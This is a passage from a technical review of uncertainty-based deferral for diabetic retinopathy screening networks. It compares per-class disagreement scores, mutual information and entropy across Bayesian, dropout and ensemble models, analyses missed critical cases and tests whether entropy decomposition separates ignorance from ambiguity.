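|---|---|---|---|
| Largest critical share (C_k) | 0.285 (0.302) | 0.419 (0.390) | 0.390 (0.314) |
| Sum of critical shares | 0.327 (0.321) | 0.436 (0.404) | 0.406 (0.333) |
| CBEC | 0.416 (0.335) | 0.197 (0.316) | 0.223 (0.237) |
| MI | 0.436 (0.339) | 0.425 (0.459) | 0.354 (not reported) |
| Entropy | 0.604 (0.401) | 0.249 (0.294) | Not reported |
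| Variance, summed over critical grades | 0.650 (0.409) | 0.463 (0.527) | 0.447 (0.414) |

Under dropout, C_k falls from first place to fifth and is about level with MI. CBEC has the lowest area in every resample. Entropy, which was among the worst scores on the Bayesian network, comes second by area and has the lowest miss rate at 80% coverage. Toure and Stephens point out that a score can do well at low coverage and less well at 80%, which is why the best score differs between the two measures.

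They attribute the fall of C_k to skewed samples. The skewness ratio, which indicates when the approximation behind C_k is unreliable, has a median of 1.125 for the top grade under dropout, compared with 0.218 on the Bayesian network. Only 22% of images pass the check for that grade under dropout, compared with 63% on the Bayesian network. These results fit their rule of using C_k when the check passes and CBEC when it fails.

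That rule fails on the ensemble. The approximation is nearly exact there, since the shares add up to 99.6% of MI on average and 85% of images pass the check for the top grade. C_k should therefore do better than CBEC, but its area is 0.390, which is much worse than CBEC's 0.223 and also worse than MI's 0.354. Toure and Stephens conclude that CBEC captures a relation between safe and critical grades that a single grade's share lacks. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the same relation helped so little on the Bayesian network. CBEC's success is also surprising because a correlation computed from five samples is very noisy.

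Another possible explanation is that the three networks differ as classifiers. At 80% coverage, accuracy on the images kept by entropy is 84.2% with the Bayesian network and 87.1% with dropout. A network that recognises critical disease more confidently would give those eyes low entropy, so an entropy flag would keep them, and the miss rate among kept images would fall. This would explain entropy's recovery without skewness. Toure and Stephens also note that entropy includes ambiguity as well as disagreement, which may help when the samples are poor.

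The published results aren't enough to choose between these explanations. They don't include grade-by-grade results for the dropout network or the ensemble, or the critical miss rate before deferral. Without that rate there is no random baseline, so it is unclear which scores beat random deferral on these two networks by the area measure. The results also omit the number of critical images kept, so the rates can't be converted into numbers of patients. The ensemble comparison leaves out both the boundary MI and entropy, which was the strongest simple competitor under dropout.

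The largest critical share has a lower area than the summed critical variance in all three tests, by 0.365, 0.044 and 0.057. This supports dividing by the average probability if a service uses per-class scores. It does not show that per-class scores are better than scores that ignore the grades, because MI does better than C_k on the ensemble and entropy does better than C_k under dropout.

The choice of network seems to matter at least as much as the choice of score. Plain entropy with the dropout network has an area of 0.249 and a miss rate of 0.294 at 80% coverage. Both are slightly lower than the best of the ten scores achieved on the Bayesian network, which is much harder to train. The ensemble has the lowest miss rate at 80% coverage in the experiment, 0.237. These comparisons are loose because the networks keep different numbers of critical images, but they give a clinic no reason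 to adopt the Bayesian network just to use C_k.

### How good was the classifier?

All of these results depend on a network that grades poorly by current standards. Its quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the reference grades on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, is 0.646. It identifies 28% of the eyes in the top grade and essentially none of the 587 eyes with mild disease, 497 of which it labels healthy. The errors on mild eyes don't affect the critical miss rate, because healthy and mild both count as safe grades, but they suggest that the network does not detect small lesions.

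Image size is a likely cause. Toure and Stephens shrink each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels. According to Uddin and colleagues, microaneurysms, the only sign of mild disease, are two to three pixels wide in a 512 by 512 image, so they would be little more than one pixel wide at 256 by 256. Uddin and colleagues use 768 by 768 images for their first stage, which separates eyes with any retinopathy from healthy ones. In their tests, increasing the size from 512 by 512 and avoiding image alterations that erase small dots raised the proportion of mild cases detected from 53% to 65%.

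*A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Doshi and Shah, 2026) reports results for a grader built on RETFound, a large network pretrained on retinal images. The system first screens out healthy eyes and then grades the rest. It is the fairest comparison for overall performance because 91% of its test images come from EyePACS, the source of 88% of the images in the pool used by Toure and Stephens. In the table, sensitivity is the fraction of eyes with moderate or worse disease that the system labels as such, and specificity is the fraction of the other eyes that it labels as not needing referral.

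| Grader | Test images | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toure and Stephens, Bayesian network | 7,948, mostly EyePACS | 0.646 (four grades) | 63% | At least 96% |
| Uddin and colleagues | 58,689, mostly EyePACS | 0.804 (five grades) | 83% | 95% |
| Doshi and Shah, RETFound grader | 733, all APTOS | 0.910 (five grades), 0.818 (four) | 96% | 92% |

The kappas are not strictly comparable. The RETFound grader's kappa drops from 0.910 to 0.818 when Doshi and Shah merge the two lowest grades, although the predictions are the same. APTOS also seems easier than EyePACS, since the system of Uddin and colleagues reaches 0.925 on APTOS and 0.785 on EyePACS. Even 0.785 is well above 0.646. On DDR, a Chinese collection, they list published kappas of 0.855 for a 2025 grader and 0.904 for one from 2026.

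Some recent papers report higher accuracy, but on test data that are less like ordinary screening. *Diabetic Retinopathy Grading with CLIP-based Ranking-Aware Adaptation* (Cho, 2026) reports 93.4% accuracy over five grades on 5,406 images from APTOS and Messidor-2, with resampling to even out the grades. *An explainable ensemble for diabetic retinopathy grading* (Civit-Masot, Luna-Perejon and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.7% on a version of Messidor-2 rebalanced with altered copies of its rarer images and with photographs from EyePACS. Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of grades, so neither figure can be compared directly with the Bayesian network's 79%.

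The difference in sensitivity matters more. At the 83% sensitivity that Uddin and colleagues measured, a grader would miss about 300 of the 1,777 critical eyes in this test set without deferring any images. The Bayesian network misses about 390 even after the best flag has sent 1,590 photographs to a human. This comparison assumes that their sensitivity would carry over to a different test set, and their definition of referral also includes unreadable photographs, which their system detects easily. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a service using a network like the Bayesian one should replace it before choosing between uncertainty scores.

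It is unclear whether C_k would help a stronger grader. A better network would miss fewer cases, and those misses may be of a different kind. If it learns to recognise the borderline cases on which its model samples used to disagree, the remaining misses could be mostly errors on which the samples all agree, making every disagreement score less useful. But better features could also make the samples disagree more often on the cases the network misses.

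### One training run, and no replication so far

Toure and Stephens resample the predictions of one trained Bayesian network, one dropout network and one ensemble, so the resampling measures how much the results depend on the particular test photographs but not how much they depend on the training run. Retraining the same design from a different starting point would change the samples and could change the order of the scores. The large differences between the three types of network make this a serious possibility. In their separate experiments on detecting unfamiliar inputs, they did train each network five times.

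The test photographs also come from the same three collections as the training photographs. Each patient appears in only one part of the data, so the network is not tested on eyes it was trained on, but the cameras, clinics and graders are shared. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about performance at a hospital outside these collections.

Toure and Stephens published the study in August 2026, in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, and no one appears to have independently replicated it. They have released their code and trained models, so another group could count the remaining misses for every score on all three networks without training anything.

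## Which dangerous errors do per-class scores still miss?

Even the best flag on the Bayesian network failed to catch about 390 of the 655 critical misses. Toure and Stephens argue that the pattern of per-class shares across the four grades can also identify what kind of mistake the network is making, which a single number like MI cannot. The pattern helps a developer who already knows the correct grade, but it gives a clinic much less information about an ungraded photograph. It also disappears when all the model samples make the same mistake.

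### Do the shares reveal the kind of error?

Toure and Stephens average the four shares over all images with a given true grade and label. "Severe" includes proliferative disease in these data.

| True grade | Label | Images | MI | C_0 (healthy) | C_1 (mild) | C_2 (moderate) | C_3 (severe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Healthy | 107 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| Severe | Moderate | 220 | 0.027 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
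| Severe | Severe | 128 | 0.026 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Moderate | Healthy | 548 | 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Healthy | Healthy | 5,447 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

Toure and Stephens point out that MI is almost the same in the first two rows but the shares differ. The moderate grade has the largest share when the network labels a severe eye healthy, and the healthy grade has the largest share when it labels a severe eye moderate. For the first error, they suggest adding training examples that separate moderate from severe disease. For the second, they suggest improving the separation of healthy from severe eyes.

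The contrast is real, but MI cannot measure it. In the second row, some samples for the 220 eyes lean towards "healthy", so the network came closer to missing those eyes than the label "moderate" suggests.

The fourth row weakens the argument because moderate eyes that the network labels healthy have almost the same shares as severe eyes that it labels healthy, with no grade differing by more than 0.001. The pattern therefore does not distinguish the worst misses from more common, less serious ones. It is also a doubtful guide to retraining, because examples that separate moderate from severe disease would do little for the 548 moderate eyes with the same pattern.

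In all three rows with the label "healthy", the moderate grade accounts for about half of the total and the severe grade for about a twelfth. The misses stand out from correctly labeled healthy eyes only because their total is twice as large, and MI already measures the total.

A clinic sees the network's label but not the true grade. The network labels 6,599 of the test photographs healthy, and their true grades are 5,447 healthy, 497 mild, 548 moderate and 107 severe. If just one in eight of the healthy eyes had shares as large as those of a typical miss, those eyes would outnumber all 655 moderate and severe misses. Averages cannot show whether this happens, because they don't measure how much the shares vary within each group.

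The table also helps explain why the largest critical share leaves so many misses unflagged. Among severe eyes, the moderate share averages 0.017 when the label is correct and 0.012 when it is "healthy". Judging by these averages, the flag would tend to send a reader the severe eyes the network had found before the ones it had missed.

### Why the pattern mostly repeats the prediction

Suppose the samples for an image disagree only about how to divide some probability between grades i and j. Whatever one grade gains, the other loses, so the two have equal variances. Each share is the variance divided by twice the grade's average probability, which gives

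C_i / C_j = μ_j / μ_i

For example, half the samples might give (0.65, 0.05, 0.25, 0.05) and the other half (0.55, 0.05, 0.35, 0.05). The averages for grades 0 and 2 are 0.60 and 0.30, and both variances are 0.0025. The shares are 0.0021 for grade 0 and 0.0042 for grade 2. Anyone who knew the two averages could have predicted that the second share would be twice the first, so the samples add only the overall amount of disagreement.

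The label is the grade with the highest average, so it always has the smaller share in such a trade. Consistent with this, a grade other than the label has the largest share in all five rows of the table. "Doubt about moderate disease" in an eye labelled healthy may therefore mean little more than that moderate disease was the second most likely grade, which the average prediction shows directly.

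Real disagreements can involve more than two grades, and the shares then contain information that the average prediction lacks. For example, two images might have the same average prediction, but the models might shift probability between healthy and moderate on one and between healthy and severe on the other. The shares would distinguish these images. A researcher could test how often this matters by predicting the type of error from the average prediction alone, then adding the shares and measuring the improvement on new images.

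Toure and Stephens also average the CBEC term for each pair of grades over the test set. The average is highest for healthy and moderate (0.0051), followed by healthy and severe (0.0024). They report that confusion across the safe–critical boundary is 2.7 times as strong as confusion within the safe group and 10.6 times as strong as confusion within the critical group, and say that this validates the boundary. But the within-group averages appear to include the zeros that the formula gives for a grade paired with itself. Leaving these out halves the ratios, to about 1.4 and 5.3. Either way, the ratios describe how this network confuses grades, whereas the boundary is justified by which patients need treatment.

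### When every sample agrees

As image C showed, a unanimous error has disagreement scores of zero. Other scores computed from the same probabilities, such as entropy, also can't distinguish a severe eye from a healthy eye when their samples are identical. Telling them apart requires information beyond those probabilities.

Near-unanimity has a similar effect. If no sample gives grade k a probability above b, then p² is at most b × p for every sample. The variance is then at most μ_k(b − μ_k), and so

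C_k ≤ (b − μ_k) / 2

If b is 0.01 for both critical grades, neither share can exceed 0.005. That is below 0.007, the average moderate share of healthy eyes with a correct label, so the flag would treat the missed eye as an ordinary healthy one.

A single dissenting sample can be enough to expose an error. If 29 samples give severe disease a probability of 0.001 and one gives it 0.30, the average is only 0.011, but the share C_k is 0.13. The advantage of dividing by the average is that C_k misses an error only when the samples are nearly unanimous.

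The published averages do not show how many of the 390 remaining misses are of this kind. A count exists for segmentation, a related task in which a program outlines organs in a scan. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) uses disagreement among five networks, each trained on a different part of the data, to find badly outlined structures in CT and MRI scans. The AUROC was 0.92 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success.

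But that figure excludes structures that the program did not outline at all, because they have no uncertainty to measure. One type of network missed 75 structures entirely, and the other missed 88. These misses are the segmentation equivalent of a classifier's confident "healthy", and excluding them makes the flag look better than it would be in a clinic.

### Why do the samples share a mistake?

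Networks trained on the same images tend to make the same mistakes. Starting them from different random numbers adds only a little variety. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), an ensemble of three networks that differed only in this way outlined brain tumours in 271 held-out cases. Its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.004 to 0.009 higher than that of a single network.

Per-class scores can miss errors that every network learns from the same wrong labels. If graders often overlook a faint sign of disease, every network learns to classify eyes with that sign as healthy. More samples cannot correct this, because each one repeats the graders' mistake. It can also be hard to tell whether a confident error is real. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) describe a skin lesion that was labeled malignant but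 had features typical of a benign one. It was one of the most confident errors, and they could not tell whether the training data had too few lesions of that type or the label was wrong.

**Shortcuts.** A network may learn to recognise a scanner or a hospital instead of the disease, if the two go together in the training data. All the samples can then rely on the same misleading cue. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) names such shortcuts as one reason chest X-ray classifiers get worse when they are moved to a new hospital, and notes that many of the resulting errors look as confident as correct answers.

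**Lesions lost when the image shrinks.** Every sample receives the same reduced image, so if the reduction has erased a microaneurysm, no sample can detect it. In *Transfer Learning and Optimized Machine Learning Techniques for Multiclass Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Yousefi, Bakrani and colleagues (2026) used retinal photographs of only 28 by 28 pixels. They enlarged the images to fit a standard network, but acknowledge that this cannot restore microaneurysms or subtle haemorrhages. The network still reached 84% accuracy, so good overall accuracy does not show that small lesions have survived.

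Samples often disagree about images unlike those in the training data, but not always. Bungert and colleagues tested a network on skin images from a clinic that was not in its training data. Some of the clinic's malignant lesions were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data. They resembled benign lesions, and the network labelled them benign with high confidence.

These causes need different remedies. Correcting wrong labels does not restore lesions that are missing from the network's input. Sharper input images can restore them, but the labels would still be wrong.

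### What have tests of failure detection found?

Since 2022, several groups have compared many confidence scores for detecting a classifier's errors. None of these benchmarks includes C_k or CBEC, but they show how hard the task is for more established scores and whether several model samples are better than one.

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine scores on six medical datasets. One was EyePACS, with 42,670 test photographs and the same safe–critical boundary that Toure and Stephens use. No other score, including those from Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of three networks, consistently beat the simplest one, which is the probability that a single network gives to its chosen label.

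The AUROC for detecting errors was above 0.75 on every dataset, well above chance. But on most datasets, a threshold that flagged 20% of the correct predictions still missed a large proportion of the errors. Ensembles also helped by making fewer errors. On EyePACS, the ensemble's AUROC for recognising referable disease was 0.918, compared with 0.899 for a single network.

Bernhardt and colleagues scored their ensembles by average probability, not by disagreement. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested MI itself in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, using six image collections, one of them medical, and 50 dropout passes per image. Their measure was like AUSC but counted all errors, so lower is better.

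With convolutional networks, MI did worse than the highest average probability in all 12 comparisons that did not involve entirely new categories. On the medical collection, MI scored 0.0074 against 0.0069 for familiar images and 0.164 against 0.151 for shifted ones, where lower is better. Differences in accuracy cannot explain this, because both scores used the same dropout passes and therefore the same predicted labels. With a vision transformer, the two were usually almost equal.

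Jaeger and colleagues also traced some confident errors to rounding. Computers usually store probabilities in a 32-bit format, which rounds values very close to 1 up to exactly 1, so predictions with different confidence become tied. Switching to 64 bits requires no retraining, and on one collection of small photographs it raised a transformer's AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95.

Bungert and colleagues applied the same measure to four biomedical tasks. The table shows percentages for the score that performed best overall, which was the highest average probability across dropout passes.

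| Task | Familiar images | Corrupted images | New clinic, dataset or batch | New variants of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 14.9 | 17.9 | 22.1 | Not tested |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 49.3 |
| Lung nodules on CT | 5.8 | 7.1 | Not tested | 11.5 |
| Cells under a microscope | 12.6 | 56.5 | 31.8 | Not tested |

The skin result for new variants is the clearest warning. Bungert and colleagues left one benign and one malignant type of lesion out of the training data, then tested the network on them. The benign type had rough skin and irregular shapes, like the malignant lesions the network had learned. Averaged over all coverage levels, about half of the predictions it kept were wrong, and the best of the nine scores reduced that figure only to 45.5%.

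The skin experiment, however, is a weak test of dropout. Its results with and without dropout are identical to every printed digit, so dropout probably did not vary that network's predictions. Dropout did vary the predictions on the chest X-rays and lung nodules, but the improvement on familiar images was small, from 15.3% to 14.9% for the X-rays and from 6.7% to 5.8% for the nodules.

These three benchmarks count every error equally. Chapagai and colleagues separate false alarms from missed findings, which is closer to the problem in screening. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on 25,554 X-rays from three sites, with up to 12 findings on each. The confidence score was the distance between a network's output and the threshold for reporting a finding.

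Its AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.69 for false alarms and from 0.70 to 0.84 for findings that the convolutional network missed. Many missed findings were near misses, in which the evidence for disease was strong but fell just short of the threshold. This is encouraging because near misses are the dangerous errors that a probability can expose. Even at 0.84, a missed finding would look safer than a randomly chosen correct negative about one time in six.

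### Looking beyond the predicted probabilities

Just before computing its final probabilities, a network summarises the image in a list of several hundred numbers, called features. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, use these features to search for confident errors. In one of their networks, which has 768 features, the top probability near any given image responds to changes in only one direction out of 768, so a prediction can be confident even when the image's features are unusual.

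Their method, CANARY, works in three steps:

1. It removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. These directions mostly separate the categories, which the top probability already reflects.
2. In the directions that remain, it measures how far a new image lies from its 100th-nearest neighbour among training images of the predicted category.
3. It converts this distance and the top probability to percentiles, then combines them with a weight that the developer tunes on validation images.

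On everyday photographs, CANARY did at least as well as the top probability in 382 of 385 tests on the CANARY paper's main measure. The gains were small. Average AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.841 for an EfficientNet-B4, the design that Toure and Stephens adapted, and from 0.854 to 0.855 for a vision transformer. The gains were usually larger for networks whose top probability was a poor guide.

Shin and Kim leave medical images to future work. CANARY might suit retinal screening, since it would compare a diseased eye that was classified as healthy with the thousands of healthy eyes in the training data. An eye with an unusual bleed might stand out even if every probability favored "healthy". But Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect an image whose features are typical of the wrong category. An eye whose only lesions vanished when the image was shrunk would probably go undetected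 for this reason.

Another idea is to show the person reading the image a saliency map, a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the prediction. They might then notice if the network looked in the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues tested an automatic version by measuring how concentrated each map was on the chest. Adding this measure to the confidence score improved the AUROC for detecting errors by at most 0.011 for either network at any site. They point out that, for one common network design, a standard type of map is an exact rearrangement of the finding's score, so it cannot provide independent evidence about whether the score is right.

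### What can catch a unanimous error?

Gheiji and colleagues point out that an uncertain prediction can prompt a second reading, more imaging or a confirmatory test. When all the model samples agree on the same wrong grade, there is no disagreement to prompt these checks, so a service has to start them some other way. Four kinds of check are possible, but the evidence for them is limited.

**Image checks before grading.** Yousefi and colleagues describe an earlier screening study in Pakistan in which a program assessed each new retinal photograph and rejected poor ones so that staff could retake them. This could prevent errors caused by blur or bad lighting. Bungert and colleagues found confident errors in which brightening had made malignant lesions look benign, and an exposure check might catch some of those. But a sharp photograph can pass the check and then lose its small lesions when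 the program shrinks it. The check should apply to the image the network receives and test whether the smallest relevant lesion would still be visible.

A second image or another test can help catch these errors. A second photograph helps most when chance caused the error, such as a reflection or a badly placed camera. The Bayesian network misses 37% of critical images. If its errors on two photographs of the same eye were independent, it would miss both 14% of the time. If the lesions are too small for the network to detect, it will miss them in both photographs, and the miss rate will stay at 37%.

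Information from the patient's other eye is easier to get, since screening usually photographs both eyes. Yousefi and colleagues mention a network that uses images of both eyes together and outperformed networks that use only one. A service could also send both eyes' images to a reader whenever either eye receives a critical label. This would not help a patient whose eyes are both confidently labelled "healthy". That patient would need a reason for another test that doesn't come from the photographs, such as a change in vision.

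**Adding a model with a different design can help.** Two programs are less likely to share a mistake if different teams built them from different data. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) combined three separately developed programs that outline the hippocampus, a small brain structure. The entropy of their combined output flagged about 92% of failed outlines, but it also flagged 35% of all cases, and only about 40% of the flagged cases were real failures.

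That is much better than random review, which would catch 35% of failures with the same effort. The different designs may not be the reason, since an ensemble of one design might also have done well on the same scans. Models with different designs can also make the same errors. Two retinal graders trained on EyePACS would still share its labelling mistakes, and two that shrink images to 256 by 256 pixels would lose the same lesions. A useful second model to pair with the Bayesian network would use higher-resolution images and be trained on photographs graded by other specialists.

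When specialists check the images that the model keeps, they can concentrate on a random sample of those it confidently labels safe. They should grade each image before seeing the model's label, because Bernhardt and colleagues cite evidence that wrong predictions can mislead even experts.

With the Bayesian network and its best flag, about 7% of the kept images labeled safe are critical. An audit of 300 of these images would find about 21 misses, enough to show that the network is unsafe to use alone. The estimated rate would have a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points.

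An audit is much better at measuring the problem than at removing it. Reading 5% of the negatives catches only about 5% of the unanimous errors, however skilled the reader. An audit also becomes less informative as the model improves. If one negative in 200 were a miss, an audit of 300 would find none 22% of the time. Finding none rules out, with 95% confidence, only miss rates above about 1%. A service that keeps 100,000 negatives a year could therefore still miss nearly 1,000 patients in that time.

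## Does the decomposition really separate ignorance from ambiguity?

An audit can find missed disease, but the remedy depends on why the model was unsure or wrong. If the training set had too few eyes of a certain kind, a human reader can grade the image and the developer can add examples. If the photograph is blurred, staff should retake it. A service could choose between these remedies by comparing MI with the average entropy of the model samples, but only if MI responds only to ignorance and average entropy only to ambiguity. In most tests, at least one of the two measures responds to both.

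### What a valid split must do

Adding training data should lower the epistemic part without changing the aleatoric part, and noisier labels should raise only the aleatoric part.

A very simple learner comes close to this. Suppose a program cannot distinguish between the photographs in a group, and estimates the fraction that are critical by counting their training labels. Its uncertainty about that fraction follows a Beta distribution, the standard choice for an unknown proportion, with the counts of critical and non-critical labels as parameters.

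| Training labels | Of which critical | Average entropy (aleatoric) | MI (epistemic) | Variance of the critical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.093 | 0.0046 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.098 | 0.0005 | 0.00002 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.557 | 0.0050 | 0.0019 |

With ten times as many labels, MI falls to about a tenth. Noisier labels, in the last row, raise the average entropy sixfold but barely change MI. Per-class variance separates ignorance from ambiguity less well. It grows almost tenfold with the noise, because 100 labels give a less precise estimate of a fraction near 0.25 than of one near 0.02. The split is slightly imperfect even here, because the total entropy is the same in the first two rows, so the average entropy rises by as much as MI falls when labels are added.

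Neural networks do not count labels for separate groups of identical images, so researchers have to test whether their estimates behave this well.

### Estimates that rise and fall together

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared nineteen methods of estimating uncertainty, twelve of which produce a spread of predictions that the entropy formula can split. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve. An image with a high estimate of one kind therefore nearly always had a high estimate of the other, and Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that the formula does not separate the two in practice.

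Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous images, so networks also have higher epistemic uncertainty on them. Mucsányi and colleagues compared the models' epistemic estimates with the disagreement between human annotators and put the unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45.

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024, revised 2026) reply in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that correlation is the wrong test. They prove that if true ignorance and true ambiguity are correlated in a dataset, valid estimates of them must be correlated too. The two are probably correlated in retinal grading. Specialists disagree about eyes on the border between mild and moderate disease, and small differences between networks also matter most for those eyes.

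The proof shows that some correlation is necessary, but it doesn't explain one as high as 0.78. De Jong and colleagues model a valid estimate as a multiple of the true uncertainty plus random error. Independent errors can only weaken a correlation, so under this model the true uncertainties would have to be correlated at least as strongly as the estimates. The figure of 0.45 suggests that their correlation is weaker, although it comes from noisy measurements and may be too low.

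The reply is more convincing about what to test instead. Many studies check only that each estimate rises with its own source of uncertainty. A program that reported the total uncertainty under both names would pass this check, because the total rises with both ignorance and ambiguity. A valid test must also check that each estimate stays the same when only the other source changes.

### Changing one source at a time

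De Jong and colleagues run two experiments for this. In the first, they train networks on between 1% and 100% of the data, with more passes over the smaller sets. In the second, they use all the data but shuffle between 0% and 100% of the labels. The true uncertainties are unobservable, so the loss of accuracy stands in for them. The results go into the *uncertainty disentanglement error*:

UDE = ¼ ( |ρ(aleatoric, noise) − 1| + |ρ(epistemic, shortage) − 1| + |ρ(aleatoric, shortage)| + |ρ(epistemic, noise)| )

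Each ρ is the correlation between an uncertainty estimate and the accuracy lost to either label noise or a shortage of data. A perfect split scores 0. A program that reported the total uncertainty as both estimates would have four correlations near 1 and score about 0.5, so a score near 0.5 means little or no separation.

On four small datasets, two of them image datasets, the entropy-based split scored 0.36 on average with a variational Bayesian method, 0.43 with deep ensembles and 0.46 with dropout. Each estimate mostly tracked its own source of uncertainty but also responded to the other. For example, the aleatoric estimate usually rose as the training set grew. For the CIFAR-10 ensemble, its correlation with data shortage was −0.90.

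No method met every criterion. The best result came from three networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, with an overall error of 0.248. Their epistemic estimate correlated at 0.97 with data shortage and only 0.015 with label noise, as a valid estimate should. Their aleatoric estimate failed because it correlated at 0.95 with data shortage.

Even these results are uncertain, partly because each ImageNet correlation comes from four points in a single run. With four unrelated pairs of normally distributed numbers, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so a value of 0.015 is weak evidence of independence. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of a change. The label-counting program's aleatoric estimate rises by only 5% when its data grow tenfold, but a steady 5% rise can produce as strong a correlation as a steady 500% one.

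### Why ignorance ends up in the aleatoric part

The average entropy of the samples measures how uncertain the individual samples are, whatever the reason. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that it therefore includes any ignorance all the samples share. Their example is a language model that ignores the text and always predicts the overall frequency of each word. Its probabilities are correct on average, although it has learned nothing about context.

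A retinal grader could fail in the same way. If every sample ignored the photograph and output the proportions of the four grades in Toure and Stephens's test set as its probabilities, MI would be zero and the aleatoric part would be 0.90 nats. The formula would attribute all of the uncertainty to ambiguous photographs, even though the grader had not learned to use them.

De Jong and colleagues found a milder version when they trained small networks too briefly on few examples. The networks learned an overly simple boundary between the categories, which raised the aleatoric estimate. The estimate also tended to rise for unfamiliar categories. When they left one category out of the training data, an ensemble's aleatoric uncertainty distinguished it from the familiar ones about as well as its epistemic uncertainty did, with average AUROCs of 0.743 and 0.741. A valid aleatoric estimate should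 have scored near 0.5. A high aleatoric estimate therefore doesn't show that retaking the photograph is the right response, because the eye may have a disease that the network has never seen.

The formula also limits how high MI, the measure of ignorance, can be for an ambiguous image. With four grades, MI and the average entropy can add up to at most 1.386 nats. If a photograph is so blurred that the average entropy is 1.2, MI cannot exceed 0.186, however few eyes of that kind the network was trained on.

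### Pretrained networks

Medical image datasets are often small, so developers commonly start from a backbone pretrained on other images. They may then fine-tune all of its weights or freeze them and train only the last layers.

De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. The pretrained ensemble had an error of 0.545, compared with 0.332 for an ensemble trained from scratch. It did slightly worse than a program that reported total uncertainty for both estimates. Most of the increase in error came from the epistemic estimate, whose correlation with label noise rose from 0.31 to at least 0.90. The pretrained networks also disagreed much less overall.

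However, the two ensembles differed in more than pretraining. The one trained from scratch had ten small networks with three convolutional layers each, while the pretrained one had three ResNet-18s. Elsewhere, the same paper gives the error of the ensemble trained from scratch as 0.415, which would narrow the gap from 0.21 to 0.13. Toure and Stephens describe the two ensembles as having the same architecture, which makes the evidence against pretraining look stronger than it is.

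Their own experiment tests a frozen backbone. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels at random, retrained, and measured uncertainty on test images with clean labels. The result is a ratio:

ratio = percentage rise in epistemic uncertainty / percentage rise in aleatoric uncertainty

A ratio of zero means the noise did not affect the epistemic estimate, and values above 0.3 are treated as a sign of substantial contamination. The table shows the size of the ratio for MI.

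| Labels replaced | Clothing pictures, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, frozen pretrained backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.023 | 0.040 | 1.830 |
| 30% | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.991 |
| 50% | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.737 |

The sum of the per-class shares gave similar results, with ratios below 0.05 for networks trained from scratch and from 0.76 to 1.97 for those with the frozen backbone. It responded to noise slightly less than MI in nine of the ten from-scratch conditions and slightly more in all five frozen-backbone conditions. The results therefore depended far more on the network than on which of the two scores was used.

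Toure and Stephens conclude that the training regime caused the difference, because the dataset and the type of Bayesian layer were the same. But one network had three convolutional layers, while the other was a much deeper ResNet. Their appendix also shows that a frozen backbone does not always produce high ratios. The Bayesian layer in the table used weight matrices that were each built from two thin matrices. With an unrestricted Bayesian layer on the same frozen features, the ratio for MI ranged from 0.03 to 0.33.

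The ratio also exaggerates the contrast between these two layers. When half the labels were replaced, MI rose from 0.0045 to 0.047 with the restricted layer and from 0.039 to 0.072 with the unrestricted one. The increases are similar, at 0.043 and 0.033 nats, but the ratios are 0.74 and 0.03, largely because the unrestricted layer's starting MI was almost nine times the restricted layer's.

Together, the two experiments suggest that pretraining can make MI respond to noisy labels, but the size of the effect is unclear. Neither used medical images. The main retinal network in the deferral experiment is Bayesian throughout, so the result for frozen backbones does not apply to it directly. The concern is greater for graders built on large pretrained networks such as RETFound, which currently perform better.

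For such a grader, high MI might mean that specialists labelled similar eyes inconsistently, not that the training set contained too few such eyes. A second reading of the existing photographs would then help more than new photographs with equally inconsistent labels. A development team could find out which problem it has by retraining its network twice, once on half the photographs and once on all of them with a tenth of the labels changed, and checking which estimate changes each time.

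### How the sampling method shapes disagreement

The amount of disagreement also depends on how the program produces its samples. Toure and Stephens's skewness check flags when lopsided samples make the per-class shares unreliable, and its results differ greatly across their three retinal models.

| Grade | Bayesian network | Dropout | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 95% | 88% | 96% |
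| 1 (mild) | 97% | 72% | 91% |
| 2 (moderate) | 82% | 54% | 92% |
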